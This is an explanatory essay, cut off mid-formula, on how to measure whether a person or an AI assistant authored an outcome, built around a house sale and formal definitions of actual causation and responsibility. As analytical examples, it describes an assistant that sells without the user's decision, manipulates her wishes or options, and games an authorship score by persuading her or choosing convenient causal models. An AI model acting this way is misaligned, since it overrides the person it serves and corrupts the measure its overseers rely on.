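# Measuring whether an outcome was authored by a person or by an AI

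## The question of who authored an outcome

When a person and an AI system produce an outcome together, it can be hard to tell which of them authored it. Philosophers, lawyers, game theorists and computer scientists have all proposed ways to settle questions like this, and some of their proposals give a numerical measure. A person authors an outcome when it comes about through a choice that was their own.

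Suppose an AI assistant answers Dana's mail, pays her bills and can sign contracts in her name, and her house is sold. Most people would call the sale hers if she decided to sell and the assistant did the paperwork, but not if the assistant chose the time and the buyer and she only found out afterwards. Cases between these two are harder to judge.

### Authorship and its neighbours

Causation is much wider than authorship. Dana's house would not have sold without the bank's loan to the buyer, but nobody thinks the bank authored the sale. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a framework for tracing responsibility when an AI system is involved, deliberately counts an actor as causally responsible if it was a cause at all, even if it was not the only or most important one. People who ask who sold Dana's house want a shorter list. *Explanation in Artificial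 Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, reports that people pick one or two causes from a sometimes endless number, and that cognitive biases affect which ones they pick.

Moral responsibility comes closer to authorship. Porter and colleagues divide it into attributability, which they describe as authorship, and accountability. Attributability requires that the person was a cause of the outcome, could practically have chosen not to be one, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Accountability also requires that the person fell short of a duty or a standard of care, so that resentment or a demand for an apology is appropriate. Dana's sale wrongs nobody, so there is nothing to hold her accountable for, but one can still ask whose doing it was. A person can also cause something without being to blame for it, as in the example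 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect.

The gap is wider still for the AI. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do, and they mark the word with an asterisk when they write about an AI's "decisions". So calling the assistant the author of the sale means only that its selection, rather than Dana's choice, determined the outcome, and doesn't imply that the assistant is guilty.

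Legal liability requires a harm and a rule. In negligence, for example, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. A sale at a fair price gives a court no basis for liability, whoever authored it.

The feeling of control is a poor guide to who authored an outcome. *Autonomy and Options*, an essay on what range of choice is good for a person, describes someone who weighs several options and picks the best, when only that one was ever open. This person feels fully in control, but something important is missing. Conversely, Dana could sign the contract between two meetings without feeling she had done anything momentous, and the sale would still be hers.

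A person's power is what they are able to bring about, whether or not they do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) similarly distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act (on some accounts, with the resources to make one's desires effective), from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentically theirs. Dana can have the power to sell her house for twenty years and never sell it. If she does sell, she loses some of her power, because she can no longer sell the house or live in it. As *Autonomy and Options* points out, people lead their lives on their own terms partly by making commitments that bind them later. A measure that rewarded only keeping options open would lower Dana's score for every such commitment.

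Several of these distinctions depend on whether the question is about the past or the future. Causation, liability and authorship are about who brought about an outcome that has already happened, while power is about what a person can still do. The answer to one question can be good while the answer to the other is bad. For example, an assistant might let Dana author the sale completely but leave her unable to manage without its help afterwards.

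### Why anyone wants a number

Suppose an AI assistant is meant to do well by Dana, and that this includes letting her run her own life. Its objective, the quantity its designers build or train it to increase, then needs a numerical term for her authorship of outcomes. Say the assistant correctly puts the value to Dana of keeping her house at 10 and of selling it at 7, but Dana wants to sell. With nothing else in the objective, the assistant keeps the house. Now add λ × a, where a runs from 0 (the outcome was none of her doing) to 1 (it was wholly hers) and λ is the weight on authorship. Obeying her scores 7 + λ and overruling her scores 10, so the assistant defers whenever λ is greater than 3. Such a term might therefore give an AI a reason to defer even when it judges better than the person does. Philosophers often describe autonomy as a barrier to paternalism, but the barrier in this example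 is limited, because the assistant still overrules Dana when the benefit to her exceeds λ, and it depends on measuring a accurately.

Not everyone would accept the sum. *Autonomy and Options* treats autonomy as one ingredient of a good life among others, which suits a weighted term, but it also describes the widely held view that a physician must respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even when the treatment would plainly be best for her. On that view, Dana's say over her house is a constraint rather than a quantity to be weighed against others. We would still need a way to tell whether someone had broken the constraint, though a yes or no might be enough.

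### Raz on being part author of a life

This idea of authorship owes a good deal to the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz, whose book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) bases its case for political freedom on the value of personal autonomy. In the central passage, quoted in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016), Raz describes the autonomous person as "part author of his own life". For Raz, whether a life is autonomous depends on what it might have been and how it came to be what it is, as well as on what it is.

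Those last two phrases are the useful ones for measuring authorship. What a life might have been concerns the alternatives, while how it came about concerns its history. A measure can get one right and miss the other, and in most of the difficult versions of Dana's story the two lead to different answers. Raz's word "part" means that he doesn't ask for sole authorship, so an assistant that finds the buyer and drafts the contract needn't count against Dana.

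Raz also distinguishes autonomy as an achievement, which a person's life has or lacks, from autonomy as a capacity, which he holds is valuable only because its exercise is. The capacity requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. In Raz's examples, a man stuck in a pit lacks adequate options because all his choices are trivial, and a woman hunted by a beast lacks them because she can think of nothing except staying alive. Burra notes that on Raz's account, manipulating someone can invade their autonomy without removing any of their options. Counting Dana's options would therefore miss some of the ways an assistant could take control of the sale from her.

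Borrowing from Raz calls for two cautions. First, he is writing about lives, or long stretches of them, while a measure of authorship has to work on single outcomes. Applying his account to an event as big as a house sale seems reasonable, but somebody could author every sale and purchase in a life that as a whole they had drifted into. Second, Raz holds that autonomy has value only when a person exercises it for the good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a recent reassessment, concludes that this is too strong. An AI designer has a separate reason to hesitate over it, because an assistant that credited Dana's authorship only when it approved of her choice would again be letting its own judgment decide, which the extra term was meant to prevent.

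### A two-variable model of the sale

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the most popular framework for linking causes to counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if something had been different) is now the structural causal model. It consists of a set of variables and an equation for how each one depends on the others. Perhaps the most prominent definition of an actual cause, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, uses these models. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) extends that definition to any model that defines counterfactuals.

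Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, introduces the method with a girl who throws a stone at a window, and the sale needs no more machinery than the stone does. Let D be 1 if Dana orders the sale and 0 if she tells the assistant to keep the house. Let S be 1 if the house sells and 0 if it doesn't. The model is:

- D = 1
- S = D

The first line records what Dana did. The second makes the sale depend on her order and not the reverse, since the variable on the left depends on the one on the right. To find out what would have happened had she decided otherwise, we replace D = 1 with D = 0 and solve again. This gives S = 0, so the house would not have sold. This replacement is called an intervention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, it overrides the equation for one variable and leaves the others alone, so it can change only that variable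 and those that depend on it. If we instead set S to 0, as if the buyer's bank had failed that morning, D is still 1, meaning Dana would still have given the order.

Every such calculation compares what happened with a baseline. For Dana's choice the obvious baseline is "keep", but other possible baselines are selling to a cousin or putting the question off for a year. Miller's survey describes a similar comparison in everyday explanation, where people ask why an event happened instead of some other event, which he calls the foil. "Why did the house sell, when she might have kept it?" and "Why did it go to this buyer, when it might have gone to another?" can have different answers.

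A common baseline for measuring the assistant's part is the null policy, under which the AI takes no action. If Dana would have rung an estate agent that afternoon without the assistant, S stays at 1 and the assistant made no difference to whether she sold. If she would have let the matter drop, S goes to 0 and the sale depended on the assistant. Dana's actual week is the same in both cases, and the two equations can't be used to tell which case is true.

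### Seven versions of the sale

Measures of authorship tend to agree on easy cases, so comparing them requires a range of harder ones. The house sells in all seven cases below. Besides D and S, the equations use A for a sale the assistant makes on its own initiative, W for Dana's wish to sell, P for the assistant's efforts to change that wish, and V for a veto.

| Case | What happens | Equations | If Dana had chosen differently |
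|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Dana tells the assistant to sell, and it does. | S = D | No sale |
| Backup | Dana tells the assistant to sell, and it does. Had she said "keep", it would have sold anyway. | A = 1 − D; S = the larger of D and A | Sale anyway |
| Switch | The assistant is going to sell. Dana picks which of two buyers gets the house. | S = 1 | Sale to the other buyer |
| Mind reader | The assistant works out what Dana wants and does it, whatever she says. She wants to sell. | S = W | Sale if only her words change, no sale if her wish does |
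| Menu | 100 offers come in. The assistant shows Dana 2 and she takes one, though she could refuse both. | S = 1 unless she refuses both | Sale on the other offer, or no sale |
| Persuasion | Dana wants to keep the house. The assistant works on her until she wants to sell, then obeys her order. | W = P; D = W; S = D | No sale |
| Rubber stamp | The assistant decides to sell and notifies Dana. Her veto would work. She never vetoes anything. | S = 1 − V | No sale |

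The order case is there as a floor. A measure that can't credit Dana with that sale isn't worth trying on the others.

Backup is an old problem. In Hitchcock's version, Suzy's stone breaks the window while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't, and people still judge that Suzy broke it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a similar example to argue about responsibility. Jones does something on his own, and Black, who would have made him do it, never has to step in. Jones seems responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. Critics reply that Black would need some sign of what Jones was about to do. If the sign guarantees the act, the example assumes that Jones's behaviour was determined, which is part of what is in dispute. If it doesn't, Jones could have done otherwise. This objection doesn't apply to Dana's assistant, which doesn't need to predict her answer because it can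 wait for it and then ignore it. Dana was free to say "keep", but saying it wouldn't have kept the house.

In the switch case, Dana makes a real choice, but it explains only why this buyer got the house. The assistant is the reason she no longer owns one. A system could easily produce dozens of such decisions, each letting a person choose a detail of an outcome that was already settled.

Reasonable people are most likely to disagree about the mind reader. *Autonomy and Options*, drawing on a distinction made by the economist Amartya Sen, imagines a person who gets what they would have chosen, because they would have chosen it, but who has no control over whether they get it. The essay calls that life deficient. Someone might answer that the sale does depend on Dana, since a different wish would have meant no sale. But it doesn't depend on anything she does. The definition of authorship requires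 a choice, and a wish that somebody else reads and acts on probably isn't one.

The worry in the menu case is that the assistant chose which two of the hundred offers Dana would see. It picked one of 4,950 possible pairs, and she then chose between the two offers in it. If it paired its favourite with an obviously bad offer, it left her very little to decide. Having 98 fewer options does not by itself show that Dana lost autonomy. She may not want to read a hundred offers, and *Autonomy and Options* gives reasons to reject the maxim that more options always mean more autonomy. For example, some options tempt people into things they had decided against.

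Persuasion and the order case look the same if we consider only what happens from Dana's order onward. In both, D = 1, S = D, and there would have been no sale if she had said "keep". They differ in where her wish to sell came from. But good advice changes wishes too, so a measure can't simply give Dana less credit for the outcome whenever the assistant has influenced her.

The rubber stamp has the opposite problem, since the sale depends fully on a veto that nobody expects Dana to use. Porter and colleagues warn that a clinician who signs off an AI system's recommendation risks being held fully liable when the system was at fault. Other writers call such a person a "moral crumple zone". Before blaming her, Porter and colleagues would ask whether she could practically have acted differently and whether she understood the situation well enough. The same questions apply to credit. Dana could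 have vetoed the sale, but she never opened the notice, so her veto is weak evidence that the sale was her doing.

### What "precise enough" means

To be precise enough for an AI's objective, a measure of authorship should meet five requirements.

To use a causal model, somebody has to list the variables, write the equations and say which variable counts as Dana's choice, which could be her wish, her words, a tap on a screen or the failure to tap. In the mind reader case, the result depends only on which of these is chosen. Hitchcock gives two minimum tests for a model, that it yields what actually happened and implies only true counterfactuals, but many models of the same story can pass both. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald treats what makes a model apt for analysing causation as a question in its own right.

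The choice of baseline needs a justification, since the outcome could be compared with other alternatives. The null policy, in which the assistant is switched off, has the advantage of being easy to state, but it can make the assistant look too helpful. If Dana has relied on her assistant for so long that she could no longer sell a house without it, almost anything it does will seem to benefit her compared with switching it off.

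A change of description shouldn't change the verdict, but this is hard to achieve. David Lewis, a philosopher who worked on counterfactuals, counted one event as a cause of another when a chain of steps leads between them, each of which would not have happened without the one before. If we apply this to the backup case with the variables D, A and S, Dana's order is not a cause of the sale. Her order becomes a cause if we also include the listing that goes up when she gives it, even though the listing was part of the case all along. The listing would not have gone up without her order. The sale would not have happened without the listing, because her order would still stand and the assistant's backup plan would not be triggered. Hitchcock shows the same reversal with Suzy's stone in flight.

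*Causes and Explanations* gives an account of causation based on structural models. It accepts that two closely related models can give different answers about what caused an outcome, and calls this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the argument to which model represents the world better. That is a fair reply when two lawyers are arguing in front of a judge, but it is less reassuring when the AI being scored also builds the model.

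The measure also has to be computable from the information an assistant would have, in the time before it must act. Two yes-or-no variables have four combinations of values, but thirty have more than a billion, and describing the affairs of an ordinary household would quickly take thirty. An assistant that has to answer an email by noon may be unable to use a definition that requires searching through every combination, even if the definition is exact.

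Finally, the assistant must have no easy way to raise the score. In the earlier example, keeping the house was worth 10 to Dana and selling it was worth 7, but she wanted to sell. If the measure gives a full score to any choice she states, the assistant can persuade her to keep the house and get a total of 10 + λ. That is 3 more than the 7 + λ it would get for doing what she first asked, however large λ is.

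## Whether a person's act caused the outcome

A person did not author an outcome they did nothing to cause, so a measure of authorship might begin by testing for causation. The usual legal test is the but-for test, which says that an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works in the order case, because the sale would not have happened without Dana's order.

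The test gives the wrong answer in the backup case, where the assistant would have sold the house even if Dana had said "keep". The equations are A = 1 − D and S = the larger of D and A, where D is Dana's order to sell, A is the assistant's own initiative, and S is the sale. If D is set to 0, A becomes 1 and S stays at 1, so Dana's order fails the test. The assistant's own initiative also fails, because A was already 0. Neither party seems to have caused the sale, even though the assistant sold the house because Dana told it to.

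Philosophers call this pattern preemption, in which one process brings about the outcome and stops another that would otherwise have done so. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) gives an example with the same equations, in which a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands by to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee plainly killed the victim, even though the victim would have died either way.

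### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause keeps the but-for test but lets us hold some of the facts fixed while we apply it. The version in Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, has three conditions. For X = x to be an actual cause of an outcome, where X can be one variable or several:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both happened.
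- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if we hold each of them at its actual value and change X to some other value x′, the outcome does not happen.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes irrelevant details from causes. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

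In the backup case, Dana's order is an actual cause of the sale because it meets all three conditions. AC1 holds because D = 1 and S = 1. For AC2, we can let W contain only A, whose actual value is 0. If we change D to 0 and hold A at 0, S is the larger of 0 and 0, so the house doesn't sell, as AC2 requires. AC3 holds because D is a single variable, and the house still sells if we change nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, get the same result from the same equations for Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his if she doesn't.

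Halpern holds A at 0 on the grounds that causation concerns what actually happened, and the assistant did not actually sell on its own initiative. But this means imagining that Dana says "keep" and the assistant keeps the house, which this assistant would not have done.

The same move gives a bad answer in the switch case, where the assistant is going to sell and Dana only picks the buyer. Let C be 1 if she picks the first buyer and 0 if she picks the second. Let R₁ and R₂ be 1 if there is a contract with the first and the second buyer respectively. Then:

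- R₁ = C
- R₂ = 1 − C
- S = the larger of R₁ and R₂

Dana picks the first buyer, so R₂ = 0. If we hold R₂ at 0 and change C to 0, there is no contract with anyone and the house doesn't sell. Her choice of buyer is therefore an actual cause of the sale, although she had no way to keep the house.

Halpern discusses a railway version of this problem, in which an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. Flipping the switch counts as a cause of the train's arrival if the model has separate variables for going left and going right, but not if it has one variable for the track the train takes. To fix this, Halpern excludes imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one, such as one where the train doesn't go left when the switch points left.

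Considering normality might help in Dana's case too. It would be abnormal for the buyer she picked to get no contract. An assistant that keeps the house when she says "keep" is behaving as it should. So if "normal" can mean proper as well as usual, her order would count as a cause and her choice of buyer would not. But somebody has to rank situations by how normal they are, and the verdict depends on that ranking.

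Whether a person's act caused the outcome has to depend on something besides the equations. Suppose we add a variable L for the listing that is posted when Dana gives her order. The backup case becomes L = D, A = 1 − D and S = the larger of L and A. These are the switch equations with different letters, and the actual values also match. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat Dana's order and her choice of buyer alike, but most people would probably say that she sold the house in the backup case and not in the switch case.

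### Dependence and production

*Two Concepts of Causation* (Ned Hall, 2004) argues that the word "cause" covers two relations. The first is dependence, in which the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. The second is production, in which the earlier event helps bring about the later one. The two usually occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

Hall separates dependence from production with a story about a bombing raid. Suzy is flying a bomber, and hundreds of miles away Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no physical process connects his fight to her plane, so Hall concludes that the shot did not produce the bombing.

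In the backup case, Dana's order produces the sale, but the sale doesn't depend on it. In the rubber-stamp case, the sale depends on her not using her veto, but on Hall's view she doesn't produce it, because omissions can't produce anything. A production test would therefore credit her with the sale she ordered and not with the one whose notice she never opened, which seems right for authorship.

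Hall thinks dependence is what matters when people decide what to do. Someone who only wants their team to win should stay on the bench if the team does better without them, even though playing is the only way they could help produce the win. He makes an exception for people who care whether they themselves brought an outcome about, which presumably includes anyone who wants to be the author of their own life.

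But production is harder to define. Hall offers his analysis only tentatively, and he accepts that verdicts about production can depend on the level of description. In his example, a device fires only when it receives two signals. Seen from outside, each signal helps to produce the firing, but inside the device, one of them works only by blocking something that would have prevented it. Engineers could easily build Dana's assistant this way, so that it prepares the sale but holds it until she says "sell". Someone who knew only about her order and the sale would think she produced the sale, while someone who read the code might think she only removed an obstacle to it.

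### How the rival definitions divide

Beckers builds on the legal scholar Richard Wright's definition of a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) of actual conditions. In a structural causal model, X = x is a direct NESS cause of Y = y if X = x, combined with some other facts that held, guarantees Y = y whatever values the remaining variables take, and those other facts alone don't guarantee it. X = x is also a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes links it to Y = y. In the backup case, D = 1 guarantees S = 1 by itself, so Dana's order is a NESS cause of the sale. But her choice of buyer in the switch case is also a NESS cause, because it leads to the first contract and the contract guarantees a sale.

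Beckers and Joost Vennekens added a further requirement, the BV definition, that some alternative to X = x would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. This rules out Dana's choice of buyer as a cause, since picking the second buyer would have led to a sale through the other contract. It also rules out her order in the backup case, because "keep" would have led the assistant to make the sale on its own initiative.

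Beckers then weakened the requirement to handle cases of preemption. Under the counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, the alternative may lead to the outcome, as long as it does not do so along the same path or part of it. "Keep" would have led to the sale through A, which is not on the path from Dana's order to the sale, so her order is a cause again. Unfortunately, her choice of buyer is also a cause again, because picking the second buyer would have led to the sale through R₂ instead of R₁.

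Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, a technical report published in May 2026, compare these definitions and find that each fails on either preemption or switches. Halpern–Pearl and CNESS accept both as causes, and BV rejects both. In their own definition, X = x causes Y = y if some alternative x′ and some set W of other variables meet three conditions:

- **C1, dependence.** Changing X to x′ and giving the variables in W suitable values changes the outcome, and no smaller set of changes would be enough. W can contain only variables that stay the same when X alone changes.
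- **C2, production.** There is a path from X to the outcome on which every variable in between changes and is itself a cause of the outcome.
- **C3, asymmetry.** If X had been x′, then x′ would not have met C1 and C2 for the same outcome.

The restriction on W means we can't hold R₂ at 0 when we test Dana's choice of buyer, because changing her choice changes R₂. With nothing held fixed, the house sells whichever buyer she picks, so C1 fails.

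C3 rules out switches that pass C1. Suppose we replace the contracts with a variable for whether each buyer is still willing. Dana's choice doesn't affect the second buyer's willingness, so we can set it to 0. Picking the second buyer then gives no sale, so her choice of the first buyer passes C1. But if she had picked the second buyer, we could have set the first buyer's willingness to 0, and that choice would have passed too. Because the two choices are symmetrical, neither caused the sale.

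The definitions also differ when two acts happen at once and each is sufficient for the outcome. Suppose Dana and the assistant each email an acceptance at the same moment, and either email would have been enough. Under Halpern's 2015 version, neither email is a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause, and each is part of it. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, each email is a cause. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) discusses two snipers whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment, and considers each clearly responsible although neither could have prevented the death.

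### The backup case, coarse and fine

Lee and Bareinboim's account handles preemption correctly only when the model contains enough detail. In the coarse model of the backup case, A = 1 − D, so changing D changes A and we can't hold A fixed. Setting D = 0 gives A = 1 and S = 1, so C1 fails and, on this account, Dana's order did not cause the sale. Lee and Bareinboim accept this result, and regard a backup that withdraws when it sees it isn't needed as having the structure of a switch.

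Now describe the same week more finely. Let B be 1 if the assistant is set on selling whatever Dana says, L be 1 if the sale she ordered goes through, and K be 1 if a sale on the assistant's own initiative goes through:

- L = D
- K = 1 if B = 1 and L = 0, and otherwise K = 0
- S = the larger of L and K

The actual values are D = 1, B = 1, L = 1, K = 0 and S = 1. Changing D doesn't change B, so this time we can vary B as well. If D and B are both 0, L and K are 0 and the house doesn't sell. Changing only D or only B wouldn't prevent the sale, so C1 holds. L changes with D and is a cause of the sale by the same reasoning, so C2 holds. For C3, suppose Dana had said "keep" and the assistant had sold the house anyway. If she had said "sell" instead, the house would still have sold, whatever the value of B, so "keep" fails C1 and C3 holds. Dana's order therefore caused the sale.

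| Definition | Switch: did her choice of buyer cause the sale? | Backup, coarse: did her order? | Backup, fine: did her order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No |
| Halpern–Pearl (2015 version) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BV | No | No | No |
| CNESS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lee and Bareinboim | No | No | Yes |

Only Lee and Bareinboim's definition ever separates the switch from the backup. They attribute this to the intermediate variables, which trace how the outcome came about. But those variables are not enough in Dana's case. If we drop B and write K = 1 − L, her order is no longer a cause, even though L and K are still in the model. The verdict depends on whether the model includes the assistant's resolve as something that could have been different.

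We can also show what the order did by describing the outcome more specifically. Suppose the house went to a neighbour, but the assistant would have sold it to a developer. If the outcome is "sold to this buyer" rather than "sold", changing D to 0 changes it, and Dana's order is a cause under every definition in the table. But "sold to this buyer" also depends on Dana in the switch case, because she chose the buyer. With the more specific outcome, she gets credit for the buyer in both cases, but we still can't tell who decided that the house would be sold.

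Lee and Bareinboim give a similar example, in which Alice and then Bob send a file to a server. Only Alice caused what the server stores if it keeps the first file, only Bob did if it keeps the last, and both did if it merges them. But if we ask only why the server has a file at all, both are causes under all three policies. People and AI systems that edit the same document are in a similar position.

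Describing the outcome in more detail doesn't help if the backup would have produced an identical outcome. Hall credits the philosopher Steve Yablo with a version of the bottle story in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock". If Suzy's throw had been off at all, the rock's onboard computer would have made the bottle shatter in exactly the same way and at the same time. Similarly, an assistant that knew Dana well might have sold to the same neighbour at the same price on the same day without Dana's order. We could still treat "sold on Dana's order" and "sold on the assistant's initiative" as different outcomes, as Lee and Bareinboim do when they let the outcome record whose rock broke the bottle, but that comes close to including the answer in the description of the outcome.

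They also suggest a repair based on the legal doctrine that a voluntary act by somebody else breaks the chain of causation. If the backup acts voluntarily, we remove the link from Dana's order to the backup's decision and hold that decision at its actual value. A is then 0, so the order "keep" would result in no sale, which makes her actual order a cause. If the backup is a mechanism, the link stays and her order is not a cause. Whether Dana caused the sale would therefore depend on whether her assistant acts voluntarily, and Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems can choose to act differently.

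### If the AI supplies the model

*Causes and Explanations* presents the dependence on a model as an advantage, and so do Lee and Bareinboim. But Beckers wants a definition of responsibility that AI systems can use in their own decisions, and such a system may well have to build its own models.

Suppose an assistant earns credit whenever something Dana did is an actual cause of the outcome. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, it can earn that credit by deciding to sell, letting her pick the buyer, and including a variable for each contract. Lee and Bareinboim's definition prevents this, but in the backup case the assistant can still determine whether Dana's act counts as a cause by including B or leaving it out. It can do so without lying, because the coarse and fine models both pass Hitchcock's two minimum tests: they yield what happened and imply only true counterfactuals.

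Adding detail to a causal model may not settle whether an act caused an outcome. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) proves that under an earlier version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, adding variables can make the verdict alternate between yes and no infinitely often, even if the new variables preserve every relation among the old ones. With suitable assumptions about normality, the verdict can change from yes to no but never back. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests that if adding detail to a model no longer changes the verdict, that is a strong reason to accept the model as detailed enough. Lee and Bareinboim prove that Halpern's alternation can't occur under their definition, but they leave open whether verdicts always survive added detail.

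A designer could fix the variables before the assistant acts, or count Dana's act as a cause only if it is one in every model on an agreed list. This stricter second rule would stop the assistant from picking whichever model gives the result it wants. But if the list included the coarse backup model, then under Lee and Bareinboim's definition Dana's order would not count as a cause of the sale.

Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. On random models with 20 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three direct causes, Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm took a median of less than a second. Checks of the older definitions exceeded a ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables.

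### Frankfurt's argument against alternatives

All these definitions compare what happened with an alternative. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that responsibility doesn't require one. His target was what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) calls the Principle of Alternative Possibilities, which makes the ability to do otherwise a condition of moral responsibility for an act. The argument goes like this:

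1. Circumstances can leave someone no alternative to an act without playing any role in bringing the act about.
2. Black's plan is a circumstance of this kind. He wants Jones to do something, and will make him do it if it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide against it.
3. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never steps in.
4. Because of Black's plan, Jones could not have done otherwise.
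5. Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, who contributed nothing to what he did.
6. So a person can be responsible for an act without having been able to do otherwise.

As *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains, Frankfurt denies that a lack of alternatives is an excuse by itself, but he doesn't deny that coercion can be one. He directs attention to the events that actually led to the act.

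The main reply challenges the fourth step. In the version taught in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, Black puts a device in Jones's brain that would activate at the first signs of a contrary decision. Jones could at least have shown those signs, and philosophers call this small alternative a "flicker of freedom". Frankfurt's defenders answer that an involuntary sign isn't something Jones does, so the mere possibility of one can hardly be what makes him responsible. A stronger form of the reply is that perhaps we hold Jones responsible for doing the act on his own, which he could have avoided even though he could not have avoided the act. The dispute continues, and *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that Frankfurt's stories shouldn't persuade anyone who starts out believing the principle.

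Dana has much more than a flicker of freedom in the backup case, since she is free to say "keep". She passes a test of authorship that requires only that she could have acted otherwise, but fails one that requires that the outcome would then have been different. A test based on alternatives therefore has to specify what could have been different.

A closer match to the Jones case would be an assistant that watches Dana for signs of wavering and would be certain to persuade her to sell if it saw any. Suppose she never wavers and orders the sale, with S = D. Her order passes the but-for test, because the intervention sets D to 0 whether or not she could have decided that way. A measure based on the number of decisions open to her would count only one and give her no credit, even though the assistant never influenced her decision. If Frankfurt is right, that measure is mistaken, and a test of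 authorship has to look at how she actually reached her decision.

### Why a yes-or-no verdict is too weak

Even a perfect definition of actual cause would leave most of the authorship question unanswered. We can add a variable E to the order case for whether the assistant carries out Dana's order, so that E = D and S = E. There would have been no sale if Dana had not given the order (D = 0), or if she had given it and the assistant had done nothing (D = 1, E = 0). Her order and the assistant's work therefore both pass the but-for test, and anything that passes it is a cause under every other definition in the table.

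In the persuasion case, the assistant's campaign, Dana's new wish and her order all pass too. In the rubber-stamp case, the assistant's decision to sell passes, and so does Dana's failure to veto it, because purely structural definitions all count omissions as causes, as Lee and Bareinboim note. The buyer's bank is also a cause, because the sale needed its loan. Some authors therefore grade responsibility instead of answering yes or no. A measure that scored every cause as 1 would give Dana and the assistant 1 each in all three cases, even though Dana decided to sell in the order case, gave in to the assistant in the persuasion case and never opened the notice in the rubber-stamp case.

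## Degrees of responsibility, blame and intention

Dana causes the sale both when she orders it and when she fails to veto it, but most people would give her more credit for the order. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade a cause by how close it came to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the person's act. The person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if the act was not a cause.

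Their main example is an election with 11 voters. When Mr B wins 6–5, each of his six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has degree of responsibility 1. When he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given voter could change the result alone, so k = 5 and each has degree of responsibility 1/6. These numbers aren't shares of a whole, because the winning voters' degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one.

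If Dana and the assistant email an acceptance at the same moment, each scores 1/2, which seems fair. But k is 0 in the order, persuasion and rubber-stamp cases, so Dana scores 1 in all three. Any act that passes the but-for test gets the top score, however little thought went into it. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They point out that the only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each of the 100 voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election.

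In the backup case, her score depends on how we model it. If we hold the assistant's own initiative at 0, as before, her order is decisive and she scores 1. But Chockler and Halpern allow a modeller to rule out unreasonable situations, such as this assistant doing nothing when she says "keep". If we rule that out and the model has a variable for the assistant's resolve to sell, that variable has to change before her order is decisive, so k = 1 and she scores 1/2. Without that variable, no permitted change makes her order decisive, and she scores 0.

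They also suggest giving the variables weights. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses. Without weights, they give each person a score of 1/2, which is right only if either load would have been enough. But they say the porch can hold 999 pounds, in which case it took both loads and each person should score 1. With a weaker porch that either load could collapse, weighting by pounds gives 0.9 and 0.1. It's hard to choose such weights when one party decides to sell a house and the other does the paperwork.

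### From responsibility to blame

A person's degree of responsibility depends on the facts, regardless of what the person knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

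Suppose Dana thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the assistant would sell even if she said "keep". Her order has degree of responsibility 1 without this backup and, on the middle reading above, 1/2 with it. Her degree of blame is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85.

To measure degree of blame, we have to choose which beliefs to use. If a patient dies from a drug's side effects that the doctor didn't know about, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed. A lawyer would argue for using the beliefs the doctor should have had.

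### Blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner replace the count of changes with a difference in probability. For an act and an alternative to it, they calculate:

δ = the probability of the outcome given the act − its probability given the alternative

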